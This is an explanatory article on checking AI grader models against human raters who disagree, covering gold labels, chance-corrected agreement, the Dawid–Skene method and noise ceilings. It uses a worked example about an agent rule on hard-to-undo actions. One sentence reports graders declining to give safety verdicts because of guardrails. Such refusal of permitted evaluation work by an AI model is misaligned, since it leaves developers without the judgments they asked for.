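# Validating model graders when human raters disagree

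## What a grader is checked against when people disagree

A model grader is an AI model that reads the output or action of another AI system and judges whether it meets a written standard. The research literature often calls this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge" and the grader a judge or an autorater. Developers use graders because human judgment is slow and expensive. A company that wants to know how often its assistant breaks a rule across a hundred thousand conversations can't pay people to read them all. Graders' verdicts are also used as rewards in training, which pushes the model towards whatever the grader approves. An error in the grader therefore produces a wrong number in an evaluation or reinforces the wrong outputs in training.

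For this reason, developers check graders before relying on them, normally by comparing a grader's verdicts with those of human raters who judge the same items against the same standard. The comparison is straightforward when the raters agree, but when careful raters disagree, someone has to decide what the grader's verdict should match.

### From a clause to a verdict

The written standard is often a specification, a developer's document describing how its models should behave. A clause, meaning one sentence or rule of the specification, can serve as a grader's instructions with very little change. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They put each statement of a specification into the grader's prompt as its rubric (the criteria for scoring), along with examples of responses that follow the statement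 and responses that violate it. They asked the grader for a verdict of true or false, an explanation and a confidence score.

Training pipelines work similarly. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), the specification has eight sections. The grader gives a yes/no verdict on each section, and the mean of the verdicts becomes a reward, so a response that passes six sections scores 0.75. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by a second reward from rubrics written for the particular task.

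Graders also judge the actions of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave at risky moments. Its graders see the user's instruction, the steps so far, the agent's next action and a description of the risk, and they label the action safe or unsafe. Several graders vote, and Shang and colleagues exclude outputs without a majority from their headline results.

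The wording of a clause matters a great deal in such a set-up. Under one OpenAI statement in the *SpecEval* audit, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also add a disclaimer and keep to generic advice. The graders marked responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the graders followed the narrow language of the statement and missed its spirit. That reading is sensible, but a person who applies rules by the letter would also mark the responses as non-compliant, so the result of a check against human labels would depend on which kind of person supplied them.

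### The usual check

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. An evaluator collects a set of items, each with one output and instructions for rating it. Several raters label every item. The evaluator then reduces each item's labels, usually by majority vote or an expert's ruling, to a single gold label that counts as the correct answer. The grader's score is the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels.

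*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, follows this pattern closely. At least two people judged whether each of 300 answers was correct, a third settled disagreements, and the grader matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time. The method suits this task because the raters had a reference answer to compare against. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used a similar arrangement for a harder judgment, whether phone-operating agents behaved safely. Two experts labelled the outputs independently, and the cases they marked as uncertain went to a third. But a gold label alone doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous or split two to one.

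Other validations keep each rater's labels separate and compare how often the grader agrees with the raters to how often the raters agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether model responses showed a particular violation, with two human labels on each of 90 items. They agreed with the grader in 86.7% of comparisons and with each other in 88.9%. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps to a written role, people rated every principle of the role after each of the model's turns. The grader agreed with them 76.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other 77.0% of the time. For clear breaches alone, both figures were about 91%. These comparisons show that the grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but not whether it disagrees with them on the same items where they disagree with each other.

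### Why careful raters differ

Raters can give different labels for several reasons. The wording may be vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which one reader may apply only to physical harm and another also to harm to feelings or reputation. Context may also be missing. For example, a rater can't tell whether a deletion is permanent without knowing whether another copy exists. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "vague" for a poorly defined concept and "ambiguous" for an instruction that lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker meant. Raters who understand the clause and the facts in the same way may still hold different values, so one may mind a small risk to a client more than another does. Some labels are slips of attention. Guerdan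 and colleagues point out that a rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one if the form allows only one. A majority vote treats all of these differences as noise around a right answer, which is clearly correct only for slips.

### Five actions, ten raters and three graders

A small invented example, with the same numbers throughout, lets us compare rival ways of scoring a grader. It uses the clause "ask before taking an action that is hard to undo". Published specifications contain similar rules. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But an agent that asked about everything would be safe and nearly useless, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details on their own "while carefully controlling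 real-world side effects".

Suppose an agent takes five actions without asking, and ten raters each judge whether each action breaks the clause. Each "yes" counts as a flag.

| Action | Raters who flag it | Flag share | Majority says it breaks the clause | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a backup | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Emailing an outside client | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Yes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
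| Overwriting a shared code branch | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Archiving 200 old emails | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | No | 0 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Renaming a local draft | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | No | 0 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The flag share is the proportion of raters who say that the action breaks the clause. It is a special case of the label distribution, which is the proportion of a population of raters who would give an item each possible label. When there are only two labels, the flag share determines the whole distribution, so if 0.8 of raters flag the email, 0.2 do not. A five-point severity scale would need a proportion for each point. Ten people are a small sample, but we will treat their shares as exact for now.

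The disagreement over the three disputed actions is understandable. Nobody can unsend the email to the client, but two raters may think the clause was never about ordinary correspondence. The shared branch is a line of work in a code repository that several programmers use, and overwriting it can destroy a colleague's changes. But a rater who knows that the old version probably survives on someone's machine may think it is easy to restore. The archived emails are all recoverable, but picking out the same 200 again could take an afternoon, and three raters count that as hard.

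The last three columns of the table give the graders' outputs. Grader A gives hard verdicts, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, which match the majority on every action. Grader B gives probabilities, all within 0.1 of the flag share. Grader C gives 0.54 every time. This is exactly the average flag share (27 flags in 50 labels), but it doesn't help anyone identify which action to stop.

### Agreement corrected for chance

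Before scoring these graders, it helps to know how far the raters agree with each other. With more than two raters, the usual method is to count the pairs of raters who agree. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and all 45 agree on the backup and the local draft. On the client email, the eight raters who flag it form 28 agreeing pairs and the two who don't form one more, so 29 of 45 pairs agree (0.64). The same count gives 21 of 45 (0.47) for the shared branch and 24 of 45 (0.53) for the archived emails. The mean over the five actions is 0.73.

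Whether 0.73 is high depends on how much agreement would arise by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives an example in which 95% of items fall into one category. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests of agent behaviour, human annotators passed only 16.7% of responses. A grader that failed every response would therefore have agreed with them in 83.3% of comparisons, a higher raw agreement than the 81.0% achieved by the actual panel of graders.

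Chance-corrected measures remove this advantage. The common formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. A grader that gives every item a failing grade scores 0. The *TraceDance* panel scored 0.40 against the human annotators, who scored 0.31 against each other.

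Three versions are in wide use, and they differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

- Cohen's kappa compares two raters and uses each one's own label frequencies. In a worked case from Artstein and Poesio, one person puts 30% of items in the first of two categories and the other puts 40% there. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and an observed agreement of 0.70 gives a kappa of about 0.35.
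- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many raters. It averages agreement over all pairs, as above, and pools everyone's labels into one set of frequencies.
- Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: it is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It tolerates missing labels and can count a near miss on a scale as less serious than a large gap. For plain categories it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

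In the example, 0.54 of all labels are flags and 0.46 are not, so two labels drawn at random from the pool match with probability 0.54² + 0.46², or about 0.50. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is about 0.45 when calculated from unrounded figures. Krippendorff's alpha is slightly higher, at 0.47, because it corrects for sample size.

The ten raters thus achieve a little under half of the agreement available beyond chance. A popular rule of thumb calls this "moderate", though its cut-offs are conventions. The figure is realistic, at least for models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three grader models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The study attributes most of their disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, and fewer to oversight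 and error, so replacing people with models does not remove the ambiguity in the clause.

A single coefficient does not show how agreement varies between actions. The value of 0.45 is an average over five actions, and the raters all agree on two of them but are divided on the other three. On the shared branch, the raw agreement of 0.47 is lower than the 0.50 expected by chance. Agreement also does not show that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, and all ten raters would be wrong about the backup if a second copy existed that none of them knew about.

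### What a faithful grader should reproduce

Fidelity is a grader's faithfulness to its target, but the human labels do not determine what the target is. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) separates two purposes for collecting such labels. Most projects need one answer per item, so they need the signal that the raters share. Others study the disagreement itself and aim to capture the raters' different perspectives. For the shared branch, which six of ten raters flag, the first purpose suggests that a good grader should output "yes", while the second suggests something closer to 0.6.

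Researchers have proposed several more exact targets. The usual one is the gold label, which the grader should match on every item. Under a more lenient standard, the grader should agree with people about as often as they agree with one another. Another option is to replace a human rater on the panel with the grader and require that the panel's agreement fall by no more than a small margin. When the disagreement itself is of interest, the grader should reproduce the full label distribution for each item. For a yes/no clause, its probabilities should match the share of people who flag an action, so that 70% of human labels on actions scored at 0.7 are flags. If careful people consider more than one answer reasonable, the grader's verdict need only be one of those answers.

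## Scoring a grader against one correct label

Scoring a grader against one gold label assumes that every item has a correct answer, that raters identify it with some error, and that combining their labels cancels out those errors. A grader is then faithful if it recovers the correct answer. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) note in *Human-Residual Steering* that most methods for aligning graders with people still target these combined labels.

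### The case for a single answer

The best argument for a gold label is that someone has to make a single decision after the grading, even when raters disagree. An agent either sends the email to the outside client or stops to ask, and a developer who filters training data either keeps an example or drops it. A grader that makes such decisions needs a standard to meet, which is why Omar and colleagues think that most projects need only the signal that raters share.

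If the developer who wrote the clause "ask before taking an action that is hard to undo" meant something specific by it, a rater who reads it differently has made a mistake, even if it was a reasonable one.

Omar and colleagues model the same picture in their simulations. Each item has a true label. A rater returns that label with some fixed probability and otherwise picks a label at random, in proportion to how common each label is. Combining labels works very well under this model. If each rater is right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and raters err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%.

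Some real tasks come close to having one correct label for each item. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with established labels, and Omar and colleagues found that the average human rater matched those labels 94% of the time. Whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on what the raters think, but this is less obvious for a label like "hard to undo".

### Majority vote and adjudication

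A majority vote is the easiest way to make the label, but it gives every rater the same weight. If one rater knows how code repositories work and four others share a misconception about them, the label will reflect the misconception.

Adjudication sends the disputed items, or all of them, to an expert. This helps when the raters lacked knowledge that the expert has. But it also makes the labels depend on one person, and Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that relying on a single trustworthy annotator leaves open how that trust was established. The choice of adjudicator can also change a grader's score. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024), Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. When the labels were ratings on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and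 colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features.

### Estimating the raters' errors and the answer together

A third method keeps the vote but estimates how much weight to give each vote. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

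For a yes/no clause, the method gives each rater two rates: the share of true violations that the rater flags (sensitivity) and the share of permitted actions that the rater leaves alone (specificity). Anyone who knew the true labels could find these rates by counting. Anyone who knew the rates could work out the likely labels. Dawid and Skene know neither, so they start from a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternate between two steps:

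1. **Estimate the labels.** Hold the raters' rates fixed. For each item, multiply the overall share of violations by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if the item were a violation. Do the same on the assumption that the item is permitted, then scale the two products so that they sum to one.
2. **Estimate the rates.** Hold those probabilities fixed and recount each rater's record. An item with a 0.9 probability of being a violation counts as nine tenths of a violation and one tenth of a permitted action. Update the overall share of violations in the same way.

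The steps repeat until the numbers stop moving. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of the first step in which the more probable label differs from the majority vote. Let their two categories be "violation" and "permitted", and let 20% of items be violations. The first rater flags 75% of violations but also 40% of permitted actions. The second flags 65% and 30%, and the third 90% and 20%. On one item, the first two raters flag and the third doesn't. The product for a violation is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for a permitted action it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of a violation is only 0.11, even though two of the three raters voted for it, because those two often flag permitted actions and the third rarely misses a violation.

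*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error. Researchers now also use it to combine labels from models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) merged the labels of two model classifiers this way, starting from 400 human gold labels. The starting point matters because the procedure finds only a local maximum, the best solution near where it began. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) mentions this limit and also states the method's main assumption, that labels are independent. More precisely, the model assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another once the true label is fixed.

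Raters who share a reading of a clause violate that assumption, because they depart from the majority on the same items. Suppose our ten raters differ only in how broadly they read "hard to undo". Two flag only the backup, two flag the backup and the client email, three flag those two actions and the shared branch, and three flag all of these and the archived emails. This reproduces the flag shares in the example exactly. Starting from the majority labels, the basic method settles after one round and assigns a probability of 1 to the shared branch being a violation, although four of the ten raters said it wasn't. The method estimates that the narrowest readers miss two in three violations and that the broadest readers wrongly flag half of all permitted actions.

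Five actions are far too few for real use, and the usual smoothing would lower the 1 slightly. More data would not change how the method treats the narrow readers, because it can represent a consistent difference in interpretation only as an error rate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each item its own difficulty, so that even able raters may do little better than guessing on the hardest items. GLAD still assumes that each item has one true label.

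### Accuracy, F1 and kappa against the gold label

Once the gold labels exist, scoring is simple. Accuracy is the plain match rate. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed violations)

Kappa works as before, with the gold labels in the role of the second rater. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

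To score the three graders in the example, we count any output above 0.5 as a flag.

| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 60% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Grader C flags everything, but its accuracy and F1 make it look better than it is. F1 doesn't count permitted actions that a grader correctly leaves unflagged, so it hides C's failure to leave any unflagged. C's kappa and balanced accuracy are the same as those of a grader with no information.

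None of the four measures separates grader A from grader B. Grader A gives both the shared branch and the backup a 1, and grader B gives the shared branch 0.6, but the cutoff turns both scores for the branch into the same label. That is fine for someone who only needs to know which actions to stop. Omar and colleagues point out that individual raters also disagree with the majority label. In the example, the average rater matches it on 82% of actions, so the graders' perfect scores are higher than people would get.

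Raw accuracy is most misleading when violations are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. The first catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms. The second catches 47 and raises 69. The second grader has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a grader that never flagged anything would score 91.7%. The second also scores higher on F1 and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38). The first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

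Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because developers often use graders to compare how frequently two models misbehave. On average, the measured difference between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A true difference of ten percentage points would appear as about six with the first grader and about five with the second. This is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy for comparing models, but a team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might still choose the second grader.

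Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts judged which of two chatbot answers was better or declared a tie. For every grader, raw agreement (the share of verdicts that matched the human label) was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points above kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, matched the human label 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred and one rejected answer, the average gap was about 10 points.

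Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for MT-Bench's three possible verdicts, a match rate of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be about 0.71 to bring kappa down to the 0.48 that they cite as typical. Much of the gap probably arises because the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues exclude every pair that people called a tie from the match rate, but apparently include those pairs in kappa. Excluding ties removes some of the hardest cases, because people saw no clear winner in them.

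Even so, their advice to report kappa next to any raw match rate is sound. They also want kappa to be the main figure, which Collot and colleagues reject. Kappa was designed for two fallible raters, and Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when one set of labels is correct. The choice of main figure therefore depends partly on how confident an evaluator is in the gold labels.

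That confidence should vary with the task. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues' graders had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, whose labels record preferences, the same graders scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that kappa varied by task for models from 2024. GPT-4o reached 0.84 on one test of instruction following and −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety, although Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the low safety scores partly to guardrails that kept models from giving a verdict.

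### When more raters change the answer

A gold label is only useful as a target if another group of raters would produce the same one. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) tested this on two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The task is to decide whether a statement is definitely correct given a short context, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each item in the development sets already had five labels, and the majority served as the gold label. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 items.

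The majority label from the wider group of raters differed from the original majority of five on 24.97% of the SNLI items and 31.77% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had selected items on which only three of the five original raters agreed. The changed labels make up 3.78% and 5.08% of the full development sets, and these figures are minimums because nobody relabelled the items with stronger agreement. But the selected items are the kind that matter for a disputed clause, so the higher rates are the relevant ones there.

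A defender of gold labels can reply that five raters were too few, and this is clearly right for some items. One context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither". The same applies to the shared-branch example. If 60% of a large population would flag the branch, a majority of five randomly drawn raters would vote against flagging it 32% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time for 101 raters.

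More raters did make the labels more stable. Nie and colleagues recruited a separate panel of 100 raters to label 200 items from each dataset again. The new panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items, but matched the original gold label on only 77.5% and 66%. Carelessness explains little of the remaining disagreement. *Distributed NLI* (2021) reports a manual check of 100 MNLI items, in which only four had more than 10 wrong labels out of 100 and none had more than 16.

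Some items have no stable majority. In one, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety". The new raters split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither". Adding another thousand raters would give a more precise estimate of the split and might produce a narrow majority, but a 51% majority would be weak evidence that the other 49% were wrong. Omar and colleagues advise using their test of whether a grader can replace a human rater only when chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the labels may contain too little shared signal. The ten raters in the example meet this threshold, with agreement of 0.47.

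The other repair is to write better guidelines. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the usual routine, in which developers write guidelines, have two or more people label a sample independently, measure their agreement, and revise the guidelines until agreement is high enough. This works well when raters differ because the wording is vague or because they lack a fact. Suppose the developer adds that an action is hard to undo if reversing it takes more than an hour. Raters would probably then agree that archiving the 200 emails breaks the clause, since picking out the same emails again could take an afternoon. Seven of the ten raters said the opposite before, so the scores of graders A and B would both fall from 100% to 80%. If the developer had instead written that an action is hard to undo only when the original can't be recovered, raters would agree just as well that archiving is allowed.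 The developer is entitled to choose either rule, and a gold label is then a proper target as long as the grader receives the same rule. But the agreement comes from the developer's decision, which no one could have inferred from the original ten labels.

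## Human agreement as the ceiling for a grader

Often nobody has written a rule that would settle the disputed items, and a developer can't expect a grader to match a gold label that the raters often miss. Developers commonly fall back on a more lenient standard and consider a grader faithful if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. Our ten raters match each other 73% of the time, so a grader that matched individual raters at that rate would meet this standard.

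Human agreement was treated as a ceiling before model graders existed. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, which compared ways of building a system to find noun phrases, seven annotators labeled 100 test sentences and scored between 83.9 and 92.9 against the reference labels. The paper treats these scores as an effective upper bound for any system trained on the annotators' data. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. For model graders, the precedent is MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) credits that work with showing that strong graders can approximate human preferences on general chat tasks.

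"Ceiling" has more than one meaning in these works. The noun-phrase study compared each person with reference labels, while the Twitter study compared people with each other.

### Four numbers from the same labels

In our example, at least four numbers could pass for the ceiling.

| Comparison | Backup | Client email | Shared branch | Archived emails | Local draft | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
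| One rater with another | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| One rater with the majority label | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Best possible single-label grader with a random rater | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Grader A with the majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row is a true ceiling. Eight of ten raters flag the client email, so a grader that flags it matches a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, and one that doesn't matches 20% of the time. No grader's match rate on an action can exceed the larger of the two shares. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives this as the exact limit when the target is a random rater, and argues that a ceiling is meaningless until the evaluator has fixed the target. Grader A reaches the limit of 0.82, and so does grader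 B if we count outputs above 0.5 as flags. Grader C gets 0.54.

The first row is not a ceiling, because A's 0.82 already exceeds 0.73. Two raters can disagree because either of them holds the minority view, but a grader that always sides with the majority disagrees only when the rater it meets is in the minority. In a large population where a share p gives the more common label, the grader's advantage on a yes/no item is:

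p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The advantage is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and reaches its maximum of 0.125 when three quarters of them agree. It remains after correcting for chance. A's kappa with individual raters is about 0.63, compared with 0.45 among the raters. A grader can therefore exceed human-human agreement without any special insight. Inoshita also cites Richie and colleagues (2022), who found in a simulation that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance.

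A grader's agreement with the majority label is not comparable to the raters' agreement with each other. A grader that matched the majority on 78% of actions would seem to beat the raters' 0.73 agreement with each other, but it would do worse than the average rater, who matches the majority 82% of the time. To compare them fairly, the evaluator should measure the grader and the human against the same target. If that target is a majority vote, the evaluator should leave out the vote of the person being compared, because that vote helps to create the majority. This changes nothing with our ten raters, but in a panel of five that splits three to two, removing one of the three leaves a tie.

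Some recent work still compares a grader's agreement with a majority label to the agreement between individual experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their graders on three tasks against the majority labels of five experts. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, and they report that each falls within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This comparison is unfair because a majority of five is a steadier target than a single expert. The graders may well be good, but the result doesn't show that they are as reliable as one of the experts.

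The ceiling also depends on who supplied the labels. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that the usual limits of expert agreement on recordings of brain activity did not apply to one dataset, TUAB, because a single team had labelled it. A model can learn to replicate one team's judgment even if other experts would disagree. A grader tuned to one adjudicator could likewise match that person more often than a second expert would.

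The true ceiling is hard to estimate from only a few raters. Suppose 60% of a large population would flag the shared branch, making the ceiling for that action 0.60. Three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority's share averages 0.76. An evaluator who used that average as the ceiling would set it far too high. Inoshita studied a collection of emotion labels with about 3.4 raters per text. With the labels grouped into seven categories, estimates of the unavoidable error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method.

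### The noise ceiling for ratings on a scale

When raters give numbers, such as a severity score from 1 to 5, evaluators usually correlate the grader's scores with the mean human rating. The mean still contains some error, so even a perfect grader could not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose each rating is the sum of a signal that all raters share and an error that is independent from rater to rater. Averaging n raters leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the error by n. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from the signal. If r is the average correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

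reliability of the mean = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

noise ceiling = √(reliability of the mean)

The square root appears because reliability is a share of variance, and a correlation is the square root of such a share.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five graders scored 1,182 items in eight Indian languages. One rubric, task quality, had a checkable answer, and two people's scores on it correlated at 0.474 on average. With r = 0.474, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.474 / (1 + 2 × 0.474), or 0.73, so the noise ceiling is √0.73, or about 0.85. Against a single rater, the ceiling would be √0.474, or 0.69, which is again well above the correlation between two people.

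The formula treats raters as interchangeable and every difference between them as error. Some differences may reflect lasting disagreement about what the rubric means, so the ceiling applies only to a grader meant to match what the raters have in common.

The same data show how much an unmatched comparison can overstate a grader's performance. The graders' scores correlated with those of individual raters at 0.418, below the human figure of 0.474. Against the mean of all three raters, which is a less noisy target, the graders' correlation rose to 0.519. That is above 0.474, but the human figure measures agreement with individual raters. Under the model above, a fourth person's correlation with the mean would be about 0.59.

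Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one rater and compare that person's scores and the graders' scores with the mean of the other two raters' scores. They report agreement as an angle whose cosine is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. On task quality, the angle was 60.7° for the graders and 56.4° for the held-out rater (correlations of about 0.49 and 0.55). The gap was larger on two subjective rubrics, linguistic acceptability (75.4° and 64.4°, or about 0.25 and 0.43) and hallucinations (73.1° and 63.8°, or about 0.29 and 0.44).

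### How developers apply the standard

*EUDAIMONIA*, a test of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, compares both its grader and its human raters with individual raters. The grader's kappa with people was 0.71, and people's kappa with each other was 0.76. Each pair of people shared only 30 items, and the pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, so the gap of 0.05 is weak evidence that the grader agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

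A second check used 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine requirements. The grader's kappa with people was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between people. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.44 as a grader of the same responses, so the standard can rule out some graders. The pooled figures hide large differences between requirements. On whether a response flattered the user, the grader matched people 70% of the time, while people matched each other 90% of the time. On whether a response imitated human speech habits, the grader matched people more often (82.5%) than they matched each other (75%). Twenty responses are too few to measure any one requirement precisely, but the overall kappa should not reassure a developer who cares about flattery.

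Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how models reply when a user disputes their answer. Their grader labelled each reply by whether the model maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The grader's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels and is not specific to the grader.

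Their other figures don't support this. The 0.52 comes from 320 replies, but the second expert labelled only 100 of them. The two experts agreed on 69 of those 100, and the grader gave the agreed label on 31 of these 69 replies (44.9%). On the other 31 replies, where the experts disagreed, the grader could match at most one expert. Its average agreement with the experts across the 100 replies was therefore at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", the grader gave the agreed label 85.2% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore about how far a model had revised its claim, including in replies where the experts agreed about that.

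Han and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 graders and three trained people marked 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. Han and colleagues first dropped graders whose scores correlated with the mean human score at less than 0.80, which left 36. They then averaged each grader's kappa with the three people and placed it within the spread of the kappas between people:

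z = (grader's average kappa − mean kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

Han and colleagues call a grader "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Twenty-three graders were human-like and four were super-consistent. They offer two explanations for super-consistency. These graders may find the right answer more reliably than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. Agreement figures can't separate these explanations, because in either case a grader that gives the majority label will agree with individuals more than they agree with each other.

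The z-score's standard deviation comes from only three numbers, because three people form three pairs. The published scores also don't follow from the printed formula. The mean kappa between people was 0.801, so a grader with a kappa of 0.798 should have a negative z, but its published z is +0.61. Han and colleagues say the human average varies with the grader in the group, which may explain the discrepancy, although their formula uses only the kappas between people.

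A wide spread among raters makes the test very easy to pass. Suppose our ten raters hold the four readings of "hard to undo" described earlier, from those who flag only the backup to those who flag everything except the local draft. Their pairwise kappas range from 0.12 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A grader with an average kappa of 0.23, one standard deviation below the mean, would count as human-like. Formal tests of whether a grader can replace a rater address the same question with more rigorous statistics.

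### Equal agreement with different errors

A grader can match the human rate of agreement while making mistakes that no person would make. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 20 of each kind in our example. One grader matches the majority on every disputed action and correctly leaves the renamed drafts unflagged, but it misses 9 of the 20 deleted backups, all of which every rater flags. It still agrees with raters 73% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, because matching the majority on the disputed actions gains it enough agreement to offset the missed backups.

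Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this pattern in real data by sorting items by how much people agreed on them. On MNLI, one of their datasets, they compared the majority of each item's five original human labels with the majority of 20 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha values.

| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Grader with the human majority |
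| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
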